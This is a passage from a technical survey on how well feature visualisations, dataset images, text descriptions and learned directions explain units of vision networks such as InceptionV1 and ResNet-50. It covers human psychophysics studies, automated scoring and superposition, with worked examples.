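### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such experiment on hidden units. Each unit is a channel of InceptionV1, with its activation averaged over all positions. In each trial, one side of the screen shows nine reference images that excite the unit strongly, and the other side shows nine that excite it as little as possible. Between them are two new photographs, the queries, one from the ImageNet photographs with the highest activations for that unit and one from those with the lowest. The participant clicks on the query they think excites the unit more, rates their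 confidence, and then learns the answer. Random guessing would be right half the time.

The references were either feature visualisations or real photographs. Ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with the feature visualisations and 92% with the photographs, and did little better than chance with no references. They were also more confident with the photographs and, when they were right, almost four seconds faster. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline that they expected the feature visualisations to beat. The gap was larger in a second experiment, where 23 participants chose correctly in 91% of trials with photographs and 72% with feature visualisations.

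Comparing synthetic images with photographs as references seems fair, even though using photographs as queries may favour the photographs. Borowski and colleagues argue that people want to know how networks respond to natural images, and that advocates of synthetic images claim these show more precisely what a unit responds to. If a synthetic image isolates the cause of a unit's activation, it should help people recognise that cause in a photograph.

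People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't, and units selected because they looked especially interpretable were not significantly easier to predict than random ones. The number of reference images mattered more. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% for photographs and 64% for synthetic images.

These scores are close to an upper limit, because Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could. Their task resembles the easiest of the three prediction tasks in the theorem, which asks only whether an activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum, and they took their queries from the two ends of the activation range. Even so, the researchers were often surprised that participants had chosen the right photograph, and couldn't explain how the participants had done it.

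### Covering part of a photograph

Advocates of synthetic images expected them to settle cases that photographs alone do not, such as the dog and the tennis ball. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by covering parts of photographs.

They started with a photograph that strongly excites a unit of InceptionV1 and covered a 90 × 90 pixel square, about a sixth of the image, with its own average colour. A program tried every position for the square and kept the two copies of the photograph that produced the lowest and highest activation. The participant saw nine reference images and had to choose the copy that excited the unit more. Someone who has learned from the references that the unit responds to dogs' heads should choose the copy in which the head is still visible.

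The researchers recruited 50 people online for each of five kinds of reference and tested 18 units. They also did the task themselves to estimate how well people can do at best.

| References | Online participants | The two lead researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds mixed | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
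| None | 60% | 62% |

The paper's abstract gives 68% for the synthetic images, presumably because of rounding. By the survey's formula, the synthetic images have a utility of 7 or 8 percentage points, and photographs are just as useful.

People reached 60% without references because the content of a photograph gives clues to the answer. A rule that always chooses the copy in which the main object remains visible is right 63% of the time, and so is a rule that chooses the copy whose square hides the less varied patch. Participants who saw the synthetic images therefore did about four points better than rules that use no information about the unit.

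Participants who saw synthetic images also agreed less with one another than those who saw no reference images. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.14 with synthetic images, 0.28 with no references and 0.33 with photographs. This is probably because people without references all looked for the most prominent part of the photograph, whereas people with synthetic images interpreted them differently from one another.

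A square of fixed size can't cover exactly the part of an image that excites a unit, so some trials may have had no clear answer. Accuracy tended to rise with the difference in activation between the two copies, although the trend was weaker for units with 3 × 3 filters than for those in the pooling branches. People did well on some units and close to chance on others, whichever references they saw. The experiment shows that, averaged over these units, people learned no more about causes from synthetic images than from photographs, although it doesn't rule out that synthetic images sometimes isolate a cause.

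### More networks and harder photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task with two different photographs and extended it to nine networks, from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. They tested 767 units, with about 30 participants for each. With photographs as explanations, participants answered about 80% of the questions correctly in every network. The researchers made no synthetic images for the two vision transformers, because there was no generally accepted method for doing so. In all the other networks, synthetic images helped less than photographs. No newer network's units were easier to predict than InceptionV1's.

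One of the nine was a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. Researchers had hoped that gradient ascent would give clearer pictures for such a network. Its synthetic images did help people more than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs still helped much more.

The results were much worse when the queries were less extreme. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues took the strongly activating queries from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top, and made the weakly activating ones correspondingly less extreme. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99 out of 100 photographs do, and the references were unchanged. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and was close to chance with synthetic images. Accuracy fell further at the 95th percentile, and a high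 score in the easier version did not guarantee a high score in the harder one.

The harder version would be unfair if a unit responded to one kind of thing at the top of its range and to another just below. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. This makes such a split less likely but doesn't rule it out, since two kinds of image can produce overlapping ranges of activation. In either case, the top images are a poor guide to how the unit responds to the photographs ranked just below them.

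### A program in place of the participants

Testing people on all of InceptionV1's roughly seven thousand units would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with a program that compares the images. It uses DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of how similar two images look. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating references, q⁺ and q⁻ the two queries, and s(q, E) the average similarity between a query and a set of references. The program computes

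D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

and gives itself a probability σ(αD) of choosing correctly, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and α is a constant fitted to a small sample of human results. A unit's score is the average of this probability over 20 pairs of queries.

The paper reports α = 0.16, which can't be right as printed. The similarities are cosines, so D is at most 4 and the probability could not exceed 0.66, but some groups of units have average scores of 0.99. The program presumably divides D by 0.16. Suppose the strongly activating query has a similarity of 0.6 to E⁺ and 0.3 to E⁻, while the weakly activating query has 0.35 and 0.5. Then D = 0.3 − (−0.15) = 0.45, and dividing it by 0.16 gives a probability of about 0.94.

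The program's scores have a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores for individual units. With 30 answers per unit, noise in the human scores would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the program to predict the 42 easiest and 42 hardest units in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 that nobody had yet tested, then recruited 236 people to test them. People found the high-scoring units easier than random ones and the low-scoring units harder.

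They then ran the program on more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Each network's average score was between 0.80 and 0.91. InceptionV1 had the highest average, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower.

The program predicts human performance very well by measuring only which images look alike. It doesn't use the unit's activations on the queries or anything else about how the unit works. So people may also succeed by matching appearances, without working out what the unit responds to. Matching appearances is adequate when the unit responds to whatever makes the images look alike, but it doesn't help with the dog and the tennis ball.

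### Choosing by elimination

Participants can also get the right answer from the weakly activating references alone. If those all show corn and one of the queries shows corn, the other query is probably correct, whatever the unit responds to. Three participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments said that the weakly activating images were important for their decisions.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. They repeated the task for ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs ranked 25,000th out of 50,000 by activation. These photographs show almost nothing about what activates the unit, so participants should have scored 50% if the task required understanding it. They were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials for ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1–62.0%)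 and 53.6% of 1,840 trials for ViT-B/32 (51.3–55.9%).

The starting point is therefore above 50%, and it differs between networks. In the 2023 comparison ResNet-50 had scored higher than ViT-B/32, but subtracting the new baselines reverses the order:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the unit's own references | 83% | 80% |
| Correct with mid-ranked references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
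| Difference | 23 points | 26.4 points |
| Difference as a share of the room above the baseline | 57.5% | 56.9% |

(Colin and colleagues give the second difference as 27 points.)

The last row of the table applies a different correction for guessing, which psychologists often use. Suppose a participant knows the answer from the strongly activating references in a fraction k of trials and uses elimination in the rest, with probability b of being right. Their accuracy is k + (1 − k)b, so k = (accuracy − b)/(1 − b). This k is nearly the same for both networks. The control shows that the raw scores can't rank networks, but the reversed ranking depends on subtracting the baseline rather than rescaling.

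The automated score probably has the same weakness. If the strongly activating references give no information about the unit, both queries are about equally similar to them, and those terms cancel in D. This leaves s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻), which is positive whenever the weakly activating query is more similar than the other query to the weakly activating references. So the program can choose by elimination, as people do. Some of the difference among the 835 networks may come from how easy elimination is.

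The occlusion experiment had no weakly activating references, and it directly measured performance without any references. The small benefit it found, about seven points, is therefore easier to interpret than the 80% or 90% in the other task.

### Pointing and describing

To remove the shortcut, Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two open tasks. They tested six vision transformers, and the features were directions found by sparse autoencoders instead of single units, so the results are only indirect evidence about units in convolutional networks. Two of the transformers were classifiers trained on labelled images. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) were foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images and can be used for many tasks.

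In both tasks, participants first saw an explanation of a feature. It consisted of a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and a heatmap of each photograph showing where the feature was active. In the pointing task, they then clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. In the describing task, they wrote a sentence about what the feature represented and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

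The researchers scored each click against a heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked pixel, and p_μ the share with a value below the average. The score is

s = 0.5 · p/p_μ if p < p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ) otherwise

If 70% of the pixels are below the average (p_μ = 0.7) and the click lands on a pixel higher than 94% of the others, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.3 = 0.9. A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call the chance level. Uniformly random clicks, however, average 0.75 − 0.5p_μ, which is 0.4 in this example.

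They measured the plausibility and agreement of the descriptions. Plausibility is the similarity that CLIP assigns between a description and crops of the strongly activating photographs. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

| | ViT-S (classifier) | ViT-B (classifier) | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
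|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing, out of 100 | 80.3 | 86 | 71 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence, 1–5 | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the classifier of the same size, on all three measures of understanding, but DINOv3 and CLIP matched the smaller classifier in the pointing task. The differences in plausibility are also small, but the usable range of scores is narrow because even mismatched descriptions and images would score about 0.19.

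People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but pointed to them least accurately and agreed least about what they were. This is a reason to be cautious about pictures in general, since most researchers who look at a feature visualisation have only their own confidence to judge it by.

Features that were active in small, compact regions were easier to understand. Across the six models, the correlation between this property and the pointing score was 0.91. The scoring formula can't easily explain this correlation, because compact features usually have a higher p_μ, which lowers the score for random clicks. ImageNet accuracy did not correlate significantly with any of the measures, but with only six models, even a fairly strong relationship could go undetected.

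The pointing task also needs a control without an explanation. In the occlusion experiment, people did well above chance just by looking for the main object, and in the pointing task someone who always clicks on the main object may often hit an active region. Colin and colleagues don't report such a control in their main text, so it is hard to tell how much of ViT-B's score of 86 comes from the explanation.

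### Scoring a description in words

A written description such as "dogs' heads" is also a prediction that the unit will be active on images that fit it and inactive on others. Programs can now write descriptions for every unit in a network, so it is important to score the descriptions reliably. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 scoring methods.

Nearly all of them start from two lists of numbers for the same set of images. One contains the unit's activations, and the other records how well the description fits each image, according to human raters, existing labels or another model. In the simplest case both lists contain only ones and zeros. Let A be the number of images on which the unit is strongly active, C the number that the description fits, and B the number in both groups. Three common scores are

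recall = B/A

precision = B/C

intersection over union = B/(A + C − B)

Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to pets, tested on images of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "pet" scores 1 on recall, precision and intersection over union. But "animal" also has a recall of 1, because every image that activates the unit shows an animal, and "dog" has a precision of 1, because every dog activates the unit. Intersection over union is the only score on which "pet" beats both alternatives, with "animal" at 0.5 and "dog" at 0.67.

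Perhaps the most common way to check a description is to show people the images that excite a unit most and ask whether the description fits. This check measures only recall. It can't detect a description that is too broad, because people don't see the images on which the unit is inactive.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests that any scoring method ought to pass. They randomly delete half of the positive labels from a correct set, as if the description were too narrow, or add false ones, as if it were too broad. The score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 methods passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall), and the area under the precision–recall curve. A method that fails either test has a serious fault, though passing both doesn't prove that it is good.

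One of the methods that failed is AUC, the probability that a random photograph on which the unit is active gets a higher prediction than a random photograph on which it isn't. Suppose a unit is strongly active on 10 of 10,000 photographs and a description fits exactly those 10. If we change the description so that it also fits 10 other photographs, the intersection over union falls from 1 to 0.5, but the AUC only falls from 1 to 0.9995, because the 10 errors are a tiny share of the 9,990 photographs on which the unit is inactive.

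Oikarinen and colleagues classify the 2023 comparison of nine networks as closely related to AUC, since its participants also had to tell an active image from an inactive one. It has the same weakness, because a participant who thinks the pet unit responds to all animals will choose correctly unless the weakly activating photograph also contains an animal. Participants can therefore be highly accurate in the forced choice with a much too general idea of the unit.

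### Checking a description on new images

Most programs describe a unit from the images that excite it most, but those images may share something irrelevant. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that tests the descriptions on newly generated images. Its method, SIEVE, first selects units whose 99th-percentile activation is much higher than their median. It then crops each unit's top 20 images to the most active region, sorts the crops into groups, and finds the phrases that best match each group. Finally, an image generator makes pictures from each phrase, and SIEVE measures the activation rate, which is the share of these pictures that excite the unit strongly.

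For one unit near the top of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the method produced both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" as descriptions. Both looked plausible from the unit's top images. On the new pictures, the activation rate was 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coat, so Ji and colleagues rejected the first description and kept the second.

In the layer of ResNet-50 just before the class scores, SIEVE's descriptions had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method. But the activation rate is close to what Oikarinen and colleagues call precision, so it favours descriptions that are too narrow. If a unit responds to any curly fur, "poodle" might score just as well as "curly dense coat". SIEVE also has an advantage on this measure because it uses the activation rate to decide which descriptions to keep.

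The output units allow a fairer comparison, because the right description of each one is its class name. Ji and colleagues measured how close each method's descriptions were to the class names and found almost no difference. SIEVE scored 0.791 and CLIP-Dissect 0.787 with one list of candidate phrases, and with another SIEVE scored 0.785 and CLIP-Dissect 0.794. The check on new images is mainly useful for rejecting wrong descriptions. It can't fully separate things that occur together, since a generator prompted for a curly coat will often draw a whole dog.

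Even a description that passed all these tests would cover only the link from the input to the unit's activation, and Oikarinen and colleagues explicitly limit their framework to that link. In the three-pixel network, someone could predict h₁ perfectly for every image without knowing that it raises A in one image and lowers B in another. Colin and colleagues chose features important to the model's predictions, but asked participants only where the features were or what they represented.

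Ji and colleagues want to avoid describing units that contribute nothing to the network's decisions, but they select units by the distribution of their activations. A unit that is very active on a few photographs and nearly inactive on the rest would be selected, even if its weights to all the classes were close to zero. In the ResNet-50 layer they studied, those weights connect the units directly to the class scores, so one could look them up.

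## Units that respond to several unrelated things, or to something missing

A short description such as "curly dense coat" can fit a unit only if the things that excite it have something in common. Olah and colleagues report that unit 55 of mixed4e in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They reject the idea that a subtle shared property explains all three, because the unit's feature visualisations contain separately recognisable cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They call such a unit polysemantic.

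Polysemantic units also make the output side harder to read. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can interpret any one of them separately.

A unit can also respond to several things that belong together. InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to dogs' heads whichever way they face. Olah and colleagues traced it to separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other before the unit combines them. They call this unit multifaceted, and treat polysemantic units as the special case in which the facets are unrelated.

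Neither wiring nor appearance alone can distinguish a unit that responds to different forms of one thing from a unit that responds to unrelated things. A network could combine cats and cars in much the same way as it combines two views of a dog's head. A shop front and a row of apples look nothing alike, but a unit for grocery stores has to respond to both. It seems more useful for explaining a classifier to ask whether the different things a unit responds to support the same classes. A dog's head is evidence for a dog from either side, while a high activation of unit 4e:55 could mean a cat or a car.

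### Why one picture shows one cause or a blend

Suppose a channel has an activation of 1 wherever there is a cat's face and 0.9 wherever there is a car front, and each position has room for only one of them. Feature visualisation maximises the average over positions. A picture full of cat faces averages 1, and replacing half of them with cars lowers the average to 0.95, so the true maximum contains no cars. Gradient ascent may still produce a picture with parts of cats in some places and parts of cars in others, because wherever the starting noise is slightly closer to a car, each small step towards a sharper car raises the activation.

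Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, suspected that this kind of blending explains why pictures of classes have odd colours and jumbled parts. Their remedy was to change the starting image. They ran all of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of bell peppers through CaffeNet, a close copy of the early ImageNet classifier AlexNet. Using the activations of a late layer, 4,096 numbers per photograph, they placed similar photographs near each other on a two-dimensional map and divided it into ten clusters. They then averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and started gradient ascent from that average instead of noise. The results included a single red pepper, a group of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For the class "movie theater", the method produced separate pictures of the rows of seats inside and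 the building at night.

Nguyen and colleagues did the same for hidden units, using the 2% of validation images that activated each unit most strongly. They found several facets at every level of the network, and more in higher layers. The number of pictures is not evidence for this, because the researchers set the number of clusters. The starting image also already contains the blurred outline of a pepper, so part of the result comes from the photographs. *Feature Visualization* says the approach has had only limited success.

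*Feature Visualization* itself makes several pictures of a unit at once and rewards them for being different. For each picture, the program calculates a table G, whose entry for channels i and j is

G_ij = Σ_p a_i(p) · a_j(p)

This is large if the two channels are active in the same places. The program then adds a diversity term to the objective:

C = − Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} cos(G_a, G_b)

where a and b run over the pictures and cos is the cosine similarity between their tables. Pictures that activate the same combinations of channels lower C, so the search pushes them apart.

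Pictures made with the diversity term suggest that unit 143 of mixed4a responds mostly to the texture of fur. Its ordinary feature visualisation has eyes and downward curves, which might be mistaken for the top of a dog's head, but some of the diverse pictures have no eyes and one has upward curves. The dataset examples are broadly consistent with this, and they include a spoon with a similar texture and colour. For unit 55 of mixed4e, the diverse pictures show cats, foxes and cars.

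The method pushes the pictures to differ, which can add irrelevant things such as eyes. It may also fail to separate the facets cleanly. A unit in mixed5a responds to many kinds of ball, but the pictures don't fall into separate groups for footballs, golf balls and tennis balls, as a person would sort them.

The photographs that most excite a unit can miss some of what it responds to if one looks at too few of them. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, one unit responds to flowers, but its top nine photographs contain none, though its synthetic images partly show them. Another unit's top nine photographs are all of human faces, but it also responds to the faces of a cat and a lion. Something that excites a unit slightly less than its main subject can appear in thousands of photographs without any of them reaching the top nine.

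### Three features in two units

Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 has a unit just for cars in one layer, but in the next layer it represents cars with units that also respond to dogs. They call this superposition. The network represents more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping patterns of activation.

Suppose two units have activations of (1, 0) for a cat's face, (0, 1) for a car front, and (0.7, 0.7) for a teapot. The first unit responds more strongly to the cat than to the teapot, and the second responds more strongly to the car. The image that most activates each unit therefore need not contain a teapot, and someone who studied both images could reasonably conclude that these units have nothing to do with teapots, even though a teapot activates both.

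A class score can still detect teapots by weighting both units equally and subtracting a threshold:

T = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1.2)

| In the image | a₁ | a₂ | a₁ + a₂ | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Teapot | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Faint cat and faint car | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

T is above zero for a teapot and zero for a cat or a car alone, but a cat and a car together give a higher teapot score than a teapot does. A better formula for T would not solve this, because a cat and a car that each excite their unit at 0.7 produce the same two activations as a teapot. No later layer can distinguish the two cases from these units alone.

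How much this matters depends on how often the features occur together. If each of the three appears independently in 1% of images, a cat and a car appear together in one image in 10,000, and only about 1% of the images with a positive teapot score lack a teapot. If each appears in 30% of images, 17% of the images with a positive teapot score lack one. Olah and colleagues make the same point about InceptionV1, where a later layer can recover the dog feature accurately as long as dogs and cars don't occur together. Recovering it from a photograph of a dog in a car would be harder.

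Larger layers have room for many more features with little overlap. If each feature in a layer of 512 units uses ten units chosen at random, two features share 0.2 units on average, so most pairs share none. In geometric terms, a space with n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

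Superposition would also explain why polysemantic units are so common. In the example, the network represents each of the three features quite precisely, but both units are polysemantic, so looking at one unit at a time is confusing.

### Units that respond to an absence

A unit may also activate strongly because something is missing from the image. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues call this an encoded absence in *What is Missing?* (2026). By their definition, a unit encodes the absence of a concept in an image if adding that concept to the image lowers the unit's activation.

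A network needs two things to encode an absence: a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept, and some source of positive input that keeps the activation up when the concept is missing. The positive input can come from another concept or from the bias. In the three-pixel network, the bright pair supplies positive input to class A through h₁, and a bright third pixel suppresses the score through h₂:

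A = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂)

Maximising A gives the image (1, 1, 0), which is also the picture of h₁. The third pixel is dark in both pictures, but brightening it would lower A, whereas it would just not raise h₁. The reader can't tell from the picture which is the case. Similarly, a picture of a unit that responds to Irish setters and to the absence of spaniels will contain no spaniels, but most pictures contain none, so the reader can't tell that their absence affects the unit.

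Many attribution methods, which divide a score among the pixels of one image, fail for a related reason. A simple version multiplies each pixel's value by the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. On (1, 1, 0) the third pixel gets 0 × (−2) = 0, even though the score depends on that pixel being dark. Hesse and colleagues point out that when the absence of something supports a class, images of that class usually don't contain it, so the method has nothing to mark.

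They propose two changes. The first is to compute the attribution for a class on images of other classes and look for negative values. On (1, 1, ¼), the third pixel gets ¼ × (−2) = −½, so it counts against A. The second is to search for the image that minimises the activation before the ReLU. For A, with a slight penalty on brightness, this gives (0, 0, 1), a picture of what suppresses it. *Feature Visualization* had already tried minimising activations, but to see more of a unit's range.

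Hesse and colleagues also trained a small network to separate images with one green pixel from images without any. Every image also contained 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels. For the "no green pixel" output, the network learned a positive weight on a channel that responds to red and blue and a negative weight on a channel that responds to green. On an image without a green pixel, ordinary attribution marked only the red and blue pixels, although they carry no information about the class. On an image with a green pixel, it marked that pixel as negative.

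For ImageNet classifiers, the researchers collected the 100 images that most excited each unit in the last layer before the classifier, and pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each. The patch came from the image regions that excited the unit least, from those that excited it most, or from a random place. VGG19 in the table is an older convolutional network, and the values are averages over all units.

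| Patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patch covers less than 5% of the image, but it removes about two thirds of the average activation in VGG19 and more in ResNet-50, while a random patch has little effect. The difference between the two was significant for all 512 units of VGG19 and for 2,036 of the 2,048 units of ResNet-50.

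These counts probably make encoded absence seem more meaningful than it is. Nearly every unit has some negative weights and therefore some input that lowers its activation, which is all the definition requires. The averages fall below zero with larger patches, so Hesse and colleagues must have measured them before the ReLU. Part of the drop may come from strongly negative values underneath the patch. The ReLU would turn these into zeros, so later layers would receive a smaller change than the table suggests.

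The examples are more informative about how the network uses the absence of a feature. In ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues took units that matter to a particular class and compared the image patches that excite them with those that suppress them. One unit is excited by border collies and suppressed by Leonbergers, another breed of dog. This makes sense for a classifier that has to separate a hundred breeds. They report that the pattern recurs across units, but they illustrate it with three and don't measure how common it is.

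Overlooking absences can have practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained a network to separate benign from malignant skin lesions, with a coloured patch added to every benign training image. The network learned to rely on the patch. A standard correction, which penalises the network whenever the patch contributes to the "benign" score, raised accuracy on images without patches from 51% to 77%. But when they put the patch on malignant images instead, the corrected network recognised only 17% of them. It still treated the absence of the patch as evidence for "malignant", even though it had stopped treating the patch as evidence for "benign".

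Also penalising the patch's effect on the "malignant" score raised this to 43%, and the accuracy without patches to 81%, the same as for a network trained on unbiased data. Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method largely removes the bias. That seems too generous, because the same network recognises 88% of malignant lesions when there is no patch, so adding one still cuts recognition by about half.

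### Whether other directions are easier to interpret

Even if single units mix unrelated things, a combination of units might not. A direction assigns a weight d_u to each unit in a layer, and its activation is the weighted sum Σ_u d_u · a_u. In the teapot example, the direction (0.7, 0.7) has an activation of 0.98 for a teapot and 0.7 for a cat or a car. Among images that show only one of these objects, a teapot activates this direction most, though it isn't what activates either unit most. The direction still responds quite strongly to cats and cars, so even the right direction needs a threshold to separate teapots from them.

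Early experiments tested whether single units are easier to interpret than random directions, which are random mixtures of units. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) found that the images that most excite a random direction seem to have as much in common as those that most excite a unit. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) rotated the axes of a layer, which replaces every unit with such a mixture but loses no information. The original units were interpretable more often than the mixtures. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than units, and considers this consistent with both results.

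The units probably have an advantage over random directions because the ReLU acts on each unit separately, which distinguishes them from other directions. But in a layer with hundreds of units, a random direction has almost no chance of lining up with a feature, so this comparison doesn't show whether directions better than the units exist. Finding that out requires searching for such directions.

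Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used K-means, a standard clustering method, to find directions in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They grouped images with similar activations into 256 clusters, as many as the layer has units, and treated the centre of each cluster as a direction. A program then measured how similar each direction's five most activating images looked. The K-means directions scored higher than both the units and the directions from a small sparse autoencoder, but the scale is arbitrary, so the size of the differences is hard to interpret.

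Clustering groups images that the network treats alike, so it is unsurprising that the top images of a cluster look alike. But Klindt and colleagues also split the units into two halves by their scores, ran K-means on each half separately, and found equally coherent directions in both. Units that seem incoherent individually can therefore carry clear features jointly, as superposition predicts. The similarity measure agreed only moderately with human judgements, and only in early layers, so they kept to an early layer.

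Principal components are another way to choose directions. The first is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. Dey, Taylor and colleagues applied this method to AlexNet in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2025). In the network's first fully connected layer, 42 components account for 80% of the variation in the activations, whereas 2,782 individual units are needed to account for the same share.

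Principal components are certain to do better in this comparison, because by construction they account for as much variation as possible. Dey and colleagues therefore also tested whether people could make sense of the components. They ordered images by their activation along a component or a unit, and showed 22 participants the correct sequence beside a shuffled one. In every layer, participants on average picked the correct sequence more often for components than for units.

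A layer never has more components than units, though, and the components are always at right angles, which limits their use when features are in superposition. A layer with two units has only two components, too few to match a cat, a car and a teapot.

Dictionary methods drop both restrictions. They learn a set of directions, the dictionary, and rewrite the activations for each image as a combination of a few of them. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared such directions with single units in three experiments, with 481 participants in all. The method they used, called CRAFT, takes the activations A of n images in a layer with p units and looks for two tables, Z and D, that make

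‖A − Z Dᵀ‖

as small as possible without any negative numbers. Each column of D is a direction, and each row of Z records how much of each direction one image contains.

For each of 80 units in ResNet-50, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that excited it most and learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants then chose between two photographs, as before, using references for either the unit or the direction. In a second experiment, the weakly activating references came from the same ImageNet classes as the strongly activating ones, or from similar classes, which made it harder to choose by elimination. A third experiment repeated this with 80 units of VGG16, a smaller relative of VGG19.

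| Network and references | Single units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary references | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched classes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched classes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with the learned directions each time, and their accuracy with them rose towards the later layers in both networks. Colin and colleagues also checked that the directions matter to the classifier, and found that the class scores were as sensitive to the directions as to the units in ResNet-50, and slightly more sensitive to the directions in VGG16.

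However, the selection step gives the directions some advantage. If CRAFT split 4e:55 into a direction for cats and another for cars, and more of the top images showed cats, the experiment would test the direction for cats and drop the one for cars. It would then compare the whole unit with only its largest component. The experiment is good evidence that the directions are easier to recognise than the mixed units, but a complete account of the layer would need all the directions, including those that are hard to recognise. Colin and colleagues leave dictionaries for whole layers to future work.

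The choice of directions also affected which network looked easier to interpret. With single units there was no significant difference between ResNet-50 and VGG16, and with learned directions ResNet-50 came out ahead. To explain this, Colin and colleagues measured how closely each direction d follows a single unit:

(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

Here ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the direction's weights and ‖d‖₂ is its length. The result is 1 for a direction such as (1, 0), which uses one unit, and 0 for (0.7, 0.7), which uses both equally. The average was 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG16, which Colin and colleagues interpret as more superposition in ResNet-50. That interpretation is plausible but not established, because the measure shows only that ResNet-50 spreads its features over more units, and a network could do that without having more features than units.

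Sparse autoencoders, the most common dictionary method in recent work, are small networks trained to make

‖a − Σ_i z_i d_i‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i|

as small as possible, where a holds a layer's activations, d_i are the learned directions and z_i their strengths. The second term penalises the use of many directions at once. In the teapot example, a dictionary with only (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rewrite a teapot perfectly, as 0.7 of each, at a total strength of 1.4. Adding the direction (0.7, 0.7) brings this down to 1, so the penalty favours a separate direction for teapots. But it also favours rewriting a cat and a car together as one very strong teapot, at a strength of 1.43 instead of 2. A sparse autoencoder can't recover what the two units have lost.

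In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers. Many units in this network respond to curves at particular angles, but some angles are missing. The autoencoders found directions that fill some of these gaps, which someone looking only at units would have missed. They also split some polysemantic units into directions that respond to a narrower range of inputs. Results vary in later models, as the 2026 pointing task of Colin and colleagues showed for vision transformers.

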